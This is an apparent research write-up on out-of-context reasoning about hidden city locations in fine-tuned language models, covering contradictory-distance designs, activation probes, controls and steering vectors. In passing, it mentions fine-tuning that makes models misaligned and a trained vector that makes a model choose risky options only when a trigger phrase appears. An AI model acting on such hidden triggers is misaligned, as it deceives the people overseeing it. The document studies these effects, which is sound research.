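| All from Paris | 1.00 | 119 km |
| All from Paris, stretched by 10% | 1.05 | 1,100 km |
| Half from Paris, half from New York | 0.90 | 2,000 km |
| Half from each of two cities 350 km apart | 1.00 | 170 km |
| From Paris, shuffled among the anchors | Near 0 | 6,000 km |

Noise alone changes the length by only about 0.001, so a length of 1.05 clearly fails the check. The two cities 350 km apart pass the length check and fail only on the residuals, so a researcher needs both checks.

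### Four designs

**Stretched distances.** Every distance from Paris is 10% too long. If the anchors surround Paris, moving the point in any direction makes some distances fit better and others worse, so the best point is still near Paris. Entity retrieval and coordinate placement therefore both predict Paris's true distances, and only distance lookup predicts stretched ones. Anchors more than about 18,200 km from Paris need to be left out, because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. Wellington, for instance, would get a distance of 20,900 km.

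A model could also link the code name to Paris and learn to add 10% to every answer. Its distances would look like those from distance lookup, but it would still name Paris. It would also stretch distances correctly on a continent missing from the training data.

In the two-city version, a random half of the anchors have distances from Paris and the other half from New York. The single point that best fits these distances is halfway between the two cities, at about 52°N, 39°W in the North Atlantic. The nearest land is the southern tip of Greenland, about 960 km away. Paris and Moscow would be a poor pair, because a model might name a real city between them, such as Warsaw, either because it worked out the location or because it recalled a known city.

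**One displaced region.** The training distances for African anchors are measured from a point 600 km south of Paris, and those for all other anchors are measured from Paris. If a quarter of the anchors lie due south in Africa and the rest are spread evenly around the compass, the single point that best fits all the distances is about 240 km south of Paris. Accra is a good held-out anchor because it is almost due south of Paris. Its predicted distance is about 4,820 km under entity retrieval, 4,580 km under coordinate placement and 4,220 km under distance lookup.

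Distance lookup also predicts a jump at the edge of the region. Cairo and Amman are about 500 km apart, but the altered data shorten Cairo's distance by about 260 km and leave Amman's unchanged. The model should also be asked how far African cities, given by their real names, are from Paris, in case training has changed where it places Africa.

With **shuffled distances**, each anchor gets the distance of another anchor chosen at random. The distances are the same as in the consistent data, but they no longer fit a single place. If a model predicts them for the training anchors better than it could by guessing a typical distance, it must have memorised them. If it learns the shuffled distances as well as the real ones, its accuracy on real training anchors is not evidence that it used a location.

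The table gives the predictions for held-out anchors, and for the city the model names, if each hypothesis holds in its pure form.

| Design | Entity retrieval | Coordinate placement | Distance lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched by 10% | Paris's true distances; names Paris | True distances from a point near Paris; names Paris if it can name a position | Distances 10% too long; the name is a guess |
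| Paris and New York | Distances from one of the two cities; names that city | Distances from the mid-Atlantic; names no city, or one on a distant coast | Each answer follows the nearest training anchors; the name is a guess |
| Displaced region | Paris's distances everywhere; names Paris | Distances from a point 240 km south of Paris; names Paris or a smaller French city | African distances up to 600 km short, the rest right; the name is a guess |
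| Shuffled | Distances from an arbitrary city, which changes from run to run; names that city | Distances from an arbitrary point; the name changes from run to run | Copies the wrong distance of the nearest anchor; the name is a guess |

Training on shuffled data can damage a model's factual recall more widely. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) describes fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on facts whose answers had been swapped with those of other facts about the same type of property. The model then gave exactly the right answer to about 11% of factual questions, compared with 29% after ordinary fine-tuning. A researcher should therefore check the model's distances between named cities after each run.

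### The two-city design with numbers

Suppose that Mexico City, Mumbai and Reykjavik are all missing from the training data.

| Held-out anchor | From Paris | From New York | From the mid-Atlantic point | Average of the two cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico City | 9,200 km | 3,360 km | 6,280 km | 6,280 km |
| Mumbai | 7,010 km | 12,540 km | 9,770 km | 9,770 km |
| Reykjavik | 2,230 km | 4,200 km | 1,710 km | 3,220 km |

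A model that has linked the code name to Paris should give the three distances in the first column, while one that places the city at a single compromise point should give those in the third.

Under distance lookup, the model's answer for Mexico City depends on the training anchors nearest to it. If the nearest is Puebla, the model should answer about 3,300 km when Puebla's training distance was measured from New York and about 9,200 km when it was measured from Paris. Under the other two hypotheses, Puebla has no special effect on the answer, so a researcher can check whether the answers for held-out anchors are close to the training distances of their nearest neighbours.

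A lookup model might also average the distances for several neighbours, about half of them measured from each city. For Mexico City and Mumbai, this average equals the distance from the mid-Atlantic point, so an answer of 6,280 km would not show that the model has a compromise location. Asking about Reykjavik would distinguish averaging from a compromise location, because Reykjavik is much closer to the mid-Atlantic point than to either of the cities the distances were measured from. As in the test with nameless places, the training data should include some short distances between named cities.

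### One compromise or two clusters

These predictions for coordinate placement assume that training minimises squared error in kilometres, as a least-squares solver does. Language models are instead trained to match a probability distribution over answers. If half of the evidence supports 9,200 km and half supports 3,360 km, a model can give each answer half the time, and its loss would be high if it answered with the average, 6,280 km.

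A single bell curve centred on 6,280 km would need a standard deviation of roughly 2,920 km to cover both distances to Mexico City. Two narrow curves, each with half of the probability and the same standard deviation as the noise (119 km), give the correct number a probability about 12 times as high. Training therefore strongly favours two clusters when the cities are far apart. When the cities are 350 km apart, the two curves overlap so much that a single curve between them fits almost as well.

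Two clusters at Paris and New York would show that the model does not use a single compromise point. They would not prove entity retrieval, because the model could have stored two positions instead of links to the two cities. Replacing both cities with nameless ocean points would help distinguish these two possibilities.

A researcher must keep the individual answers to see a split. *Connecting the Dots* used the median of 100 answers, which was reasonable for consistent data but would hide two clusters. If the model answers from Paris 60 times and from New York 40 times, and the answers in each cluster scatter by 420 km, the median for Mexico City is about 8,800 km, which looks like a slightly inaccurate answer from Paris. With 50 answers from each city, the median is halfway between the two middle values, or about 6,280 km. This is the distance expected from a compromise point, though the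 model may never have given that answer.

A plot of all 100 answers for each held-out anchor would show the clusters. To find their locations, one can fit two points, x₁ and x₂, by minimising

Σᵢₖ min[(d(x₁, aᵢ) − ŷᵢₖ)², (d(x₂, aᵢ) − ŷᵢₖ)²]

where ŷᵢₖ is the k-th answer for anchor i. Each answer counts only towards the point that fits it better. Two points always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison should use anchors left out of the fit. The researcher also needs to do this separately for each run, because five runs that settle on Paris and five that settle on New York would look like a split when pooled.

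Questions about which city the code name refers to need the same treatment. Asking for every city it could be, and sampling many answers, would reveal a second city that a single answer leaves out.

### Contradictions within one anchor and across anchors

The two-city design gives each anchor only one distance, so the contradiction appears only when we compare different anchors. A researcher could instead give the same anchor two distances, with one document putting City 50337 at 9,200 km from Mexico City and another putting it at 3,360 km.

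When the training data gives two different distances for the same anchor, a model fits it best by giving each distance about half the time. All three hypotheses allow this for training anchors, so a split there is little evidence of how the model stores the place. The split is still a useful check that the model can learn to give two different answers to the same question. The original data may already have had mild contradictions of this kind. If the team drew new noise for each phrasing, two documents about the same anchor could differ by up to 400 km before rounding.

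When the distances contradict each other only across anchors, a model can memorise one distance for each training anchor and make no errors beyond the noise. It has no memorised distance for a held-out anchor, so its answers about held-out anchors show whether it uses Paris, New York, a point between them or the nearest training anchor.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied contradictions about a single fact. They trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of fictional people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. For about half of these people, the model's top answer came from the second biography. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the conflict appeared only from about layer 40, where the prediction became less certain. The researchers suggest that separate circuits store the two facts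 and compete in the late layers. Their test could not have produced a compromise, because two universities or employers cannot be averaged.

The documents should replace real city names with code names such as "City 50337", about which the model has learned no facts that a false distance could contradict. A false distance from Paris would conflict with what the model has already learned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on claims they already represent as false can make them misaligned, which would make the distance results harder to interpret.

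The wording must not reveal which city a distance came from, either. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on conflicting biographies written in different styles. In about 64% of comparisons, the model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style version. Named sources matter too, since models absorb more from sources that the rest of the training data supports, according to earlier findings summarised in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025). The Paris and New York documents should therefore use the same phrasings and the same mix of miles and kilometres, and cite no sources.

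### What Mixture of Functions shows

The nearest published evidence on learning from two sources at once comes from Mixture of Functions, a task in *Connecting the Dots*. Each run used two of five simple functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, without naming them. Each training document gave three inputs with their outputs, all computed with one of the two functions, chosen at random. With x − 1 and 3x, a first input of −9 could give −10 or −27, and nothing in the prompt showed which.

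GPT-3.5 learned this distribution almost perfectly. The team drew 256 answers to each question about a first output and measured how close each of the two correct outputs came to making up half of the answers. A model that averaged the two outputs would have answered about −18 or −19 and scored badly. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on contradictory numbers can produce two clusters of answers instead of an average.

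The fine-tuned models were much worse at identifying the two functions, though they could detect that there were two and give the larger or smaller of the two possible outputs. A model trained on distances from both Paris and New York might likewise sort them correctly into two groups but be unable to name both cities.

Mixture of Functions differs from the two-city design in two important ways. Its contradiction is within one question, so splitting the answers is the best a model can do even on its training data. The three examples in each document also always came from the same function, so the model could use the first answer to work out the other two. A distance document contains only one distance, and nothing in training teaches the model to stick to one city. If it gives distances to Mexico City and Mumbai in one reply, it might measure the first from Paris and the second from New York.

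### How much corruption it takes

The same design can show how strongly a model favors Paris when fewer anchors are measured from New York. The table compares this with random corruption, in which the wrong distances aren't consistent with any single city. The last column assumes wrong distances are typically off by 5,000 km.

| Corrupted anchors | Shift of the least-squares point if their distances come from New York | Typical shift if their distances are random |
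|---|---|---|
| 5% | 260 km | 100 km |
| 20% | 1,090 km | 200 km |
| 50% | 2,920 km | 320 km |

If a model matches the frequencies in its training data, it should answer from New York 5%, 20% and 50% of the time at the three doses. For one anchor, five New York answers out of 100 could easily be chance, so testing the lowest dose requires answers from many anchors.

Random and consistent errors may also affect the split differently. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that only matched frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct solution. In a model with 86 million parameters, the share was 59% when the errors were random but 49% when they all followed one false rule. Distances from New York agree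 with each other, like errors that follow one rule, so we might expect a model to resist them less than random distances.

This single-author preprint withdraws three claims from its first version and uses no model larger than about 3 billion parameters. One of its corrections concerns comparing the correct answer with one particular error. That comparison gave a success rate of 87%, far above the real preference for the correct answer, because the remaining probability was divided among many possible errors. With random corruption, the researcher should therefore compare the probability of Paris's distance with the combined probability of all the possible wrong distances.

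If the model had a strong prior for famous cities, its answers would stay at Paris when 5% or 20% of the anchors point elsewhere, and perhaps even at 50%. That result alone wouldn't prove that fame is the cause. A solver that minimises absolute errors instead of squared ones also stays close to Paris at 20%, because it gives less weight to a few very wrong distances. Training on token probabilities can have a similar effect.

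The control is to corrupt the data for a nameless place, such as a point in the ocean, in the same way. If making 20% of the distances come from New York leads the model to answer New York for the ocean point but not for Paris, the difference probably comes from what the model already knows about Paris. A more direct test is the reverse, with 80% of the distances from an obscure town and 20% from a famous city. A strong enough prior would make the model answer as if it were in the famous city, even though most of the data contradict that. The Ankara models suggest this could happen, since they named Istanbul without any corrupted distances.

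### When the answers fit no place

Large residuals after training on contradictory data can come from inaccurate answers as well as from distance lookup. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes a useful control from a study of a model trained on Manhattan taxi routes. The street map reconstructed from the model's routes was incoherent. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added errors to real routes at the same rate and reconstructed the map again. This second map was much closer to the real one.

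The same control works for distances. A researcher can take the true distances from Paris, add random errors as large as the model's errors for named cities, and find the point that best fits the results. If the model's answers for the code name fit a single point much worse than these altered distances do, ordinary inaccuracy is not enough to explain the poor fit.

Even then, the model might represent a location but use it unreliably. *World Modeling in Transformers* traced the taxi model's failures to moments when it lost track of its position on an accurate internal map, especially on long routes unlike those in training. These failures had made the map seem incoherent.

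## Reading coordinates from the model's activations

The taxi model's activations contained an accurate map of Manhattan even though its routes looked incoherent. Similarly, a language model could have a good position for a code name and still give distances that fit no single place. A linear probe can test whether the activations encode that position, without relying on the model's answers.

### Fitting the probe

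The first step, before fine-tuning, is to run thousands of place names through the model in the same short prompt and record the activations at the last token of each name. The last token matters because activations depend only on the text up to that point, so City 50337 and City 50312 have the same activations at "City 503".

For one layer, let A be a table with one row per place, containing that place's activation, and let Y be a table of the places' true positions. After subtracting the average from every column of both, the researcher looks for the weights W that minimise

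‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. The first term is the prediction error and the second penalises large weights. The solution is

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. This method is called ridge regression. The penalty is needed because an activation often has 4,096 numbers or more, so an unpenalised probe could fit accidental patterns in the places it was given. To choose λ, the researcher tries several values and keeps the one that works best on places left out of the fit.

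If Y held latitudes and longitudes, the longitudes would jump from 180° to −180° at the 180° meridian. Suva in Fiji is at 178°E and Apia in Samoa, about 1,150 km away, is at 172°W. A linear probe that reads both correctly must assign a longitude of 3°E to an activation halfway between theirs, which places it in the South Atlantic off Angola. Degrees of longitude also shrink towards the poles, so fitting a probe in degrees gives an east-west error of 56 km in Oslo the same weight as one of 111 km in Singapore.

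Unit vectors avoid both problems. Y then has three columns, one for each component, and the point halfway between Suva and Apia is in the Pacific. *CartoVec* (2026) converts coordinates to unit vectors before feeding them to a neural network, for the same reason.

The length of the predicted vector also helps show whether the probe found a location. If a ridge probe can't extract any location information from an activation, it returns roughly the average of the positions it was fitted on. For a typical dataset of places from English Wikipedia, that average points, by a rough estimate, to the far north of Europe and has a length of about 0.5 instead of 1. A short vector pointing to Scandinavia therefore probably means that the probe found nothing, though it could be mistaken for a near miss on Paris.

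The researcher should test the probe on a random fifth of the places and, separately, on whole regions left out of the fit. The researcher then keeps the probe's weights fixed and applies it to the code name at every layer, before and after fine-tuning. The reading before fine-tuning shows where the probe puts an unknown code name by default. The researcher should also take readings for known cities both before and after fine-tuning, because training may shift the activations of every place name, not just the code name's.

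### What published probes have found

Researchers have read coordinates from language models for several years, with growing accuracy. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, asked whether the arrangement of cities in a model's activations matches real geography. They put the names of 3,527 cities into sentences such as "He lives in X" and fitted probes to the activations of three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The linear probes were off by 3,100 to 4,500 km on average, accurate enough to identify the right continent at best. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, did about as well.

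Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used larger models and 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and buildings. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the probe accounts for. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that. Linear probes on Meta's Llama 2 models reached 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Accuracy was much lower for places within New York City, at 0.36 for the largest model.

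In the forum post *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) refitted the probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three-dimensional coordinates. The average error on held-out places was 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. This figure slightly understates the error, because jacob_drori left out about 7,000 places whose country the model could not name.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reused Gurnee and Tegmark's data and reported errors in kilometres. It compared two language models with Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector based on the words and links around it.

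| Source | Read from | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Liétard and colleagues | GPT-2 | 4,498 km (mean) |
| Liétard and colleagues | BERT, large version | 3,077 km (mean) |
| Barenholtz | Wikipedia2Vec, no language model | 2,448 km (median) |
| Barenholtz | Pythia-2.8B | 1,192 km (median) |
| Barenholtz | Llama-2-7B | 758 km (median) |
| jacob_drori | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 860 km (mean, through the Earth) |

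These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and there seem to be no published worldwide probe errors for newer ones. Decoupes and Guille probed models up to early 2025, but only for French towns. Chu and colleagues probed their fine-tuned 2025 and 2026 models and found signs of spatial organisation within Los Angeles and London, but their prompts contained the location, whereas in this test the model has to recall the location of a code name. Newer models may well give more precise readings, since accuracy has risen with model size, so anyone running the test should measure the chosen model's error first.

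### Whether the probe reads a map or a list of countries

A probe can predict coordinates well even if the model contains no map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might have a separate direction for each country, representing whether a place is in it. A latitude probe could then add up these directions, weighting each by its country's latitude, and so give every place in France the latitude of the middle of France. In that case the geography would be in the probe's weights, because they were fitted to coordinates the researcher supplied.

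This objection turned out to be important. Barenholtz calculated that predicting the average position of each place's true country would give an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the probe on Llama-2-7B. Within countries, the probe's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

Holding out regions is a natural check because the probe cannot have learned the coordinates of a country it was never fitted on. Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time and measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than the place itself. For the largest model, holding out the country raised this share from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Barenholtz held out whole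 continents, and every probe did worse than guessing the missing continent's average coordinates. With Europe held out, the typical error for Llama-2-7B was 34 degrees of latitude. Some of the failure may come from fitting degrees instead of unit vectors, especially for the Americas, where longitudes were off by about 150 degrees.

This is a serious problem for a point in the ocean, which belongs to no country. If the probe mainly adds up country memberships, it may misread the point even when the model has stored its position correctly. Before trusting the probe at 30°N, 40°W, a researcher should train it without the Atlantic islands and check whether it can locate the Azores and Bermuda. The researcher can also write the point's coordinates in words in the prompt and check whether the probe recovers them from the activations.

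A related objection is that the coordinates come from which words appear together in text. Places near each other share languages, weather and neighbours, so their names appear near similar words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, argue that these regularities make cities' coordinates linearly readable. They prove the link for simple word-vector models, and their predictions also match large language models.

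This objection applies less to distance-fact fine-tuning than to ordinary probing. In the Locations data, every anchor city appears with its code name in the same number of documents, whether it is 2,000 or 15,000 km away. Counting which names appear together therefore gives almost no information about where City 50337 is, except that cities within 2,000 km are missing. If the probe finds the right place, the information must have come from the stated distances and directions, though the model could still have used them to link City 50337 to Paris.

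### Too coarse for Ankara and Istanbul

Istanbul is about 350 km from Ankara, less than half the probe's 758 km median error on Llama-2-7B. If the probe's errors follow a bell curve in each direction, that median corresponds to a standard deviation of about 640 km along the line between the two cities. A reading for Ankara would then fall closer to Istanbul about 39% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. Reducing this to 5% would require a median error of about 125 km.

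The same probe is precise enough to tell a point in the middle of the ocean from Lisbon. Lisbon is about 3,000 km from 30°N, 40°W, and on the same assumption the probe would confuse the two only about 1% of the time. This estimate also assumes that the probe works as well at sea as on land, which the Azores check is meant to test.

A model's answers can be more precise than a probe of its activations. *Coordinates from Context* found that Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters were off by about 216 km on average when they stated the coordinates of places in words. The places and models differ from those in the probe studies, so the comparison is loose. The location implied by 100 distance answers is also likely to be much more precise than a worldwide probe, with an estimated error of about 84 km. The two measurements are best used together, with the implied location for precision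 and the probe to test whether the code name has a position on the same map as known cities.

Fitting the probe on one region can help, because a worldwide probe gains most from telling countries apart and may neglect smaller differences. Barenholtz removed the part of Llama-2-7B's activations that a linear map could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe to what was left. The new probe's predictions correlated more strongly with true positions within countries than the worldwide probe's did, reaching 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The activations therefore held more local detail than the worldwide probe used, but a correlation of 0.55 reduces the typical error by only about a sixth compared with guessing the middle of the country.

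Decoupes and Guille fitted a regional probe on 100 French towns and tested it on 900 others. The probe was consistently more accurate when the prompt asked where the town was, or for its coordinates, than when it gave only the town's name. Gurnee and Tegmark had found that asking for the coordinates made little difference, but that putting ten random tokens before the name clearly reduced accuracy. The two studies may disagree because Decoupes and Guille read the final layer, where the model is already computing its next word. Whatever the reason, it makes sense to try several prompts.

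Averaging over prompts reduces only the part of the error that changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose the probe places Ankara the same 600 km off in every prompt, plus 300 km of scatter between prompts. The typical error is about 670 km for one prompt and about 600 km for the average of 25 prompts.

A better way to deal with the constant part is to compare the probe's reading for the code name with its readings for the real names "Ankara" and "Istanbul" in the same prompts, instead of with the cities' true positions. If the probe wrongly puts the real Istanbul near Sofia, it should also put a code name linked to Istanbul near Sofia, so the shared error cancels. The match may not be exact, since the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that a code name can be linked to a city without copying the real city's activations.

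### Paris's coordinates at the code name

If a probe successfully reads a famous city's coordinates, that is evidence against pure distance lookup. But for such a city, even a perfect probe cannot distinguish entity retrieval from coordinate placement, because a code name that the model has linked to Paris also gets Paris's coordinates.

If the code name stands for a place with no name, the probe's reading can help show whether the model worked out the location or recalled a known city. If the probe returns 30°N, 40°W for an ocean point, no known city could have supplied those coordinates, and the model represents the code name's position along the same directions as the positions of named places. A reading at Lisbon would suggest that the model linked the code name to Lisbon, provided that the probe passed the check on the Atlantic islands.

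For towns and for points near a famous city, it helps to check which known city the code name most resembles, as well as estimating its position. The researcher can average each known city's activations over many prompts and compare them with the code name's, usually by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Raw cosine similarity can barely distinguish one city from another. In the large version of RoBERTa, Liétard and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.94 between cities in the same country and 0.93 between cities in different countries. Subtracting the average activation of all cities first should make the differences clearer. For the code names, the researcher should subtract the average over IDs that never appeared in training, because otherwise each code name may most resemble the other code names, which all consist of "City" followed by five digits.

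The next step is to compare the nearest named neighbours with the probed position. For the hidden place 800 km west of Perth, the code name is probably linked to Perth if Perth is by far the closest match and the probe also gives Perth's position. If no city stands out and the probed position is well out to sea, the model has more likely placed the code name by coordinates. A strong match with Perth and a probed position out at sea would suggest a mixture of the two, such as "a long way west of Perth".

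A second probe can look for facts that the distance documents never mention. Liétard and colleagues fitted probes for the populations of cities, and their small neural networks had between 50% and 71% less error than the same networks fitted on shuffled populations. If the model has linked a code name to Perth, such a probe should predict a population of around two million, whereas a bare position in the Indian Ocean has no population. Unseen IDs are again the control, since the word "City" alone may raise the probe's prediction.

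### Controls for a successful reading

A shuffled-label control tests how much a probe can achieve by fitting noise. The researcher gives each place the coordinates of another, fits the probe again and tests it on held-out places. Liétard and colleagues did this ten times for each model and compared the errors:

error reduction = 1 − (probe's error / error with shuffled labels)

For the large version of BERT, the errors were 3,077 km and 6,911 km, a reduction of 0.55. A value of 0 would mean the probe had learned nothing about geography.

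An untrained model is another useful control, because even random weights pass on some information about the input. *World Modeling in Transformers* reports an R² of 0.988 for street intersections in its taxi model and about 0.5 for the same network with random weights. Without that control, a reader could mistake an R² of 0.5 for evidence that the model had learned a map. Fixed word vectors, such as those in Barenholtz's comparison, show how much location information is available without processing context.

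None of these controls involves the code names. Each run in the Locations set-up has five hidden places, so the researcher can also shuffle which city is paired with which code name. There are 120 possible pairings. If the readings have nothing to do with the cities, the correct pairing has a 1 in 120 chance of giving the smallest total distance between readings and cities. This test works with a coarse probe because the closest two of the five cities, Paris and Lagos, are about 4,700 km apart.

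### When the probe finds nothing

A failed reading is harder to interpret than a successful one. The simplest explanation is that the model has no position for the code name, but the model may instead have one that the probe does not read.

The information could be at another token. Gurnee and Tegmark read the publication dates of news headlines more accurately from a full stop placed after the headline than from its last word. Similarly, a model might not work out the location of City 50337 until the end of the question, so the researcher should also fit and apply probes at later tokens.

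The model could also encode the position non-linearly. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a non-linear probe performing much better than a linear one as a sign of this. For named places the difference is small. In Gurnee and Tegmark's largest model, using a small neural network instead of a linear probe raised R² only from 0.91 to 0.93. Fine-tuning could change this. Decoupes and Guille found that coordinates were harder to read linearly from the chat versions of Llama models than from the base versions, but they could not tell whether the later training had removed the information or only made it less linear.

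Experiments on fully known maps show that how well information can be read from a model's activations depends heavily on the probe. Xia and colleagues could read the coordinates of their invented places with a linear probe. But when given the activations for two places, a linear probe predicted the distance between them with an R² of only 0.20, although the model could learn to state such distances accurately. The low score is unsurprising because distance is not a linear function of coordinates. For a model trained on shortest routes, the linear probe also read positions much less accurately, with its average error rising from 3.01 to 18.68.

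Finally, the model could encode the position linearly but along different directions from those it uses for known cities. This could explain why Park's probe misplaced Atlantis cities after distance training. Five hidden places are too few to find such directions, so the researcher would need to train the model on many more. With 300 hidden places and 50 anchor cities each, one distance per pair gives 15,000 documents, fewer than in the original dataset. At the original noise level, 50 distances still fix each place to within about 34 km. The researcher can then fit a new probe on 240 of the code names and test it on the other 60.

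If the new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the activations contain enough information to locate the code names, but they may not contain a position. The least-squares solution for a location is a linear function of the cosines of the distances, so a linear probe could compute the location from a stored list of those cosines, or approximate it from a list of distances. The new probe could therefore succeed even under distance lookup, if the model stores its list in the code name's activation.

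The original probe is less prone to this problem, because the researcher fits it only on named places. Even so, a correct reading for an ocean point would not prove that the model uses that position to answer questions. To test that, the researcher would need to edit the probed directions and check whether the answers change.

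## Changing and removing what fine-tuning added

Before editing a code name's position, a researcher needs to know what fine-tuning changed. In Gemma 3 12B, the change can be as small as a single steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to the model's activations to change its behaviour. Wang and colleagues found this after starting with a much larger change.

### From 170 million numbers to one vector

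Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to the feedforward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, but not to the attention heads. In one version they trained adapters, which are LoRA's pairs of thin matrices, for three weight matrices in every layer. These adapters contained roughly 170 million numbers. In another version they trained an adapter for one matrix in one layer, which contained about 1.2 million numbers.

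The larger version did worse. With adapters in every layer, the model had negligible accuracy on the Locations test questions. With a single adapter, it had what the paper calls "non-trivial" accuracy for Tokyo, but only at layers 14 to 16. The Functions task showed the same pattern, except that layer 2 was best.

The researchers think the single adapter probably helps by preventing overfitting. Similarly, in Park's result, training on distances fitted the data in a way that bypassed the map. With an adapter in every layer, training can produce the right numbers in many ways without making the model treat the code name as Tokyo. However, the paper doesn't report distance errors for the all-layer model, so we can't tell whether it had learned the distances and failed only at naming the city.

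A rank-64 adapter could add vectors in 64 directions, depending on the token. To see what it added, the team compared the block's output with and without the adapter for 40 tokens, half from a training document and half from a passage about Admiral Nelson. Almost all of the 780 pairs of added vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The adapter therefore used almost only one direction, though the vectors could differ in length and sign. This measurement did include Locations.

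Oddly, the adapter added the same direction to a passage about Nelson. Each training set described a single hidden city, so the model never had to tell one code name from another, and the adapter could have pushed every place towards Tokyo. Asking the fine-tuned model about a code name that was not in its training set would show whether this happened.

The team then froze the whole model and trained just a steering vector of 3,840 numbers, which they added only at the code name. This also gave non-trivial accuracy for Tokyo at layers 14 to 16. The researchers decide which tokens receive the vector, so the model doesn't have to learn to recognise the code name. The result shows that one vector is enough, but not that ordinary fine-tuning always finds one.

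A researcher could test that by removing the shared direction from the adapter's output and asking for the city's name again. Wang and colleagues instead took the direction from the adapter and added it on its own. This worked on Functions in early layers, though less reliably than the adapter.

Later work supports the steering-vector account for a different task. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) trained models to behave in a certain way and tested whether they could describe that behaviour. A rank-1 adapter was enough for them to do so, and a single steering vector captured most of the effect. There seems to be no published follow-up for Locations, so the detailed evidence still covers only one city and three layers.

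### What a fixed vector can do

The location was much more likely worked out while the vector was being trained than at test time. The trained vector is the same for every question, and it is the only thing the frozen model keeps from the training data. Its 3,840 numbers could in principle hold 500 distances, but the frozen layers would also need a method for unpacking those distances and finding the place that fits them. GPT-3.5 could not find the place even with 200 documents in its prompt.

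The same argument counts against distance lookup, at least for this set-up. Ordinary training would not have led Gemma to develop layers that read a list of distances from one activation. As Byrnes argued in the forum discussion, the vector has to work through mechanisms the model already had.

A fixed vector can produce different answers to different questions. In another task, the team trained a vector to make the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. They added the vector at the final token of every prompt, and the model still behaved differently with and without the trigger. Early evidence suggests that the vector changed which earlier tokens the attention heads attended to. In Locations, later layers could similarly combine one vector at the code name with each anchor city to produce a different distance for each city. That vector could either link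 the code name to Tokyo or encode a position at Tokyo.

Comparing the trained vector with the real city's activations might show whether the model recalls a known city or works out the location. The team averaged the activations for a real name such as "London" over many uses and subtracted those for the code name. Adding this difference in early layers also worked well on the test questions. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to this difference, and vectors from different seeds had low similarity to each other. However, both published comparisons plot Functions, not Locations.

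For Tokyo, the paper lists the vocabulary tokens closest to the vector taken from the adapter. They include "teger", "URI" and "engender", and have no obvious connection with Japan. For a model trained to be cautious, the same method gave words such as "cautious" and "lowering". The Tokyo list is weak evidence either way. Layer 15 is only about a third of the way through the model, so a vector there could make later layers recall Tokyo without resembling the output for the word "Tokyo".

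Even if the low similarity holds for Locations too, it is evidence only against the trained vector being a direct copy of the city's representation, because many different vectors may trigger the same city. Suppose every trained vector has a useful part of length 1, identical in every run, and a leftover part of length 3 in a random direction. The cosine similarity between two runs is then about 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, even though the parts that affect the answer are identical.

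Such leftovers are likely because each vector started as a random vector of length 1, and the team did not use weight decay, which would have gradually shrunk the parts that did nothing. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found a similar mismatch in models trained to reason. Steering vectors at many layers gave similar gains, but the shifts from early-layer vectors became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers. Similarity also varies by task. *Interim Research Report*, an earlier post about risky and safe behaviour, found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the directly trained vector and the one from LoRA.

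Averaging the vectors from five seeds would take little compute and would test whether they share a useful part. If they do, that part keeps its full length in the average while the rest shrinks from 3 to about 1.3, so the average should work at least as well as a single vector. If each run instead learned its own way to arrive at Tokyo, the average contains only a fifth of each and may not work at all.

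### Earlier edits to geographic directions

None of these comparisons shows whether the model uses a position. To test that, a researcher has to change the position and see what happens to the answers. Some researchers have made such edits, but apparently no study published in 2025 or 2026 moves a place along coordinate directions and then checks the distances the model gives for it.

The closest precedent is Heinzerling and Inui's *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024). They looked for directions in activation space that track numbers such as birth years, populations and longitudes, using 1,000 well-known people or places for each property. They then moved the activations for 100 others along those directions in 80 steps and recorded Llama 2 13B's answers. For birth years, the size of the edit and the year in the answer had a rank correlation of 0.84.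 For longitude, the correlation was only 0.55, perhaps partly because longitude jumps at the 180° meridian.

They also found that how well a probe reads a property poorly predicts how well edits to that property work. Elevation was the hardest of the six properties to read, with an R² of 0.43, but edits to it had a correlation of 0.88.

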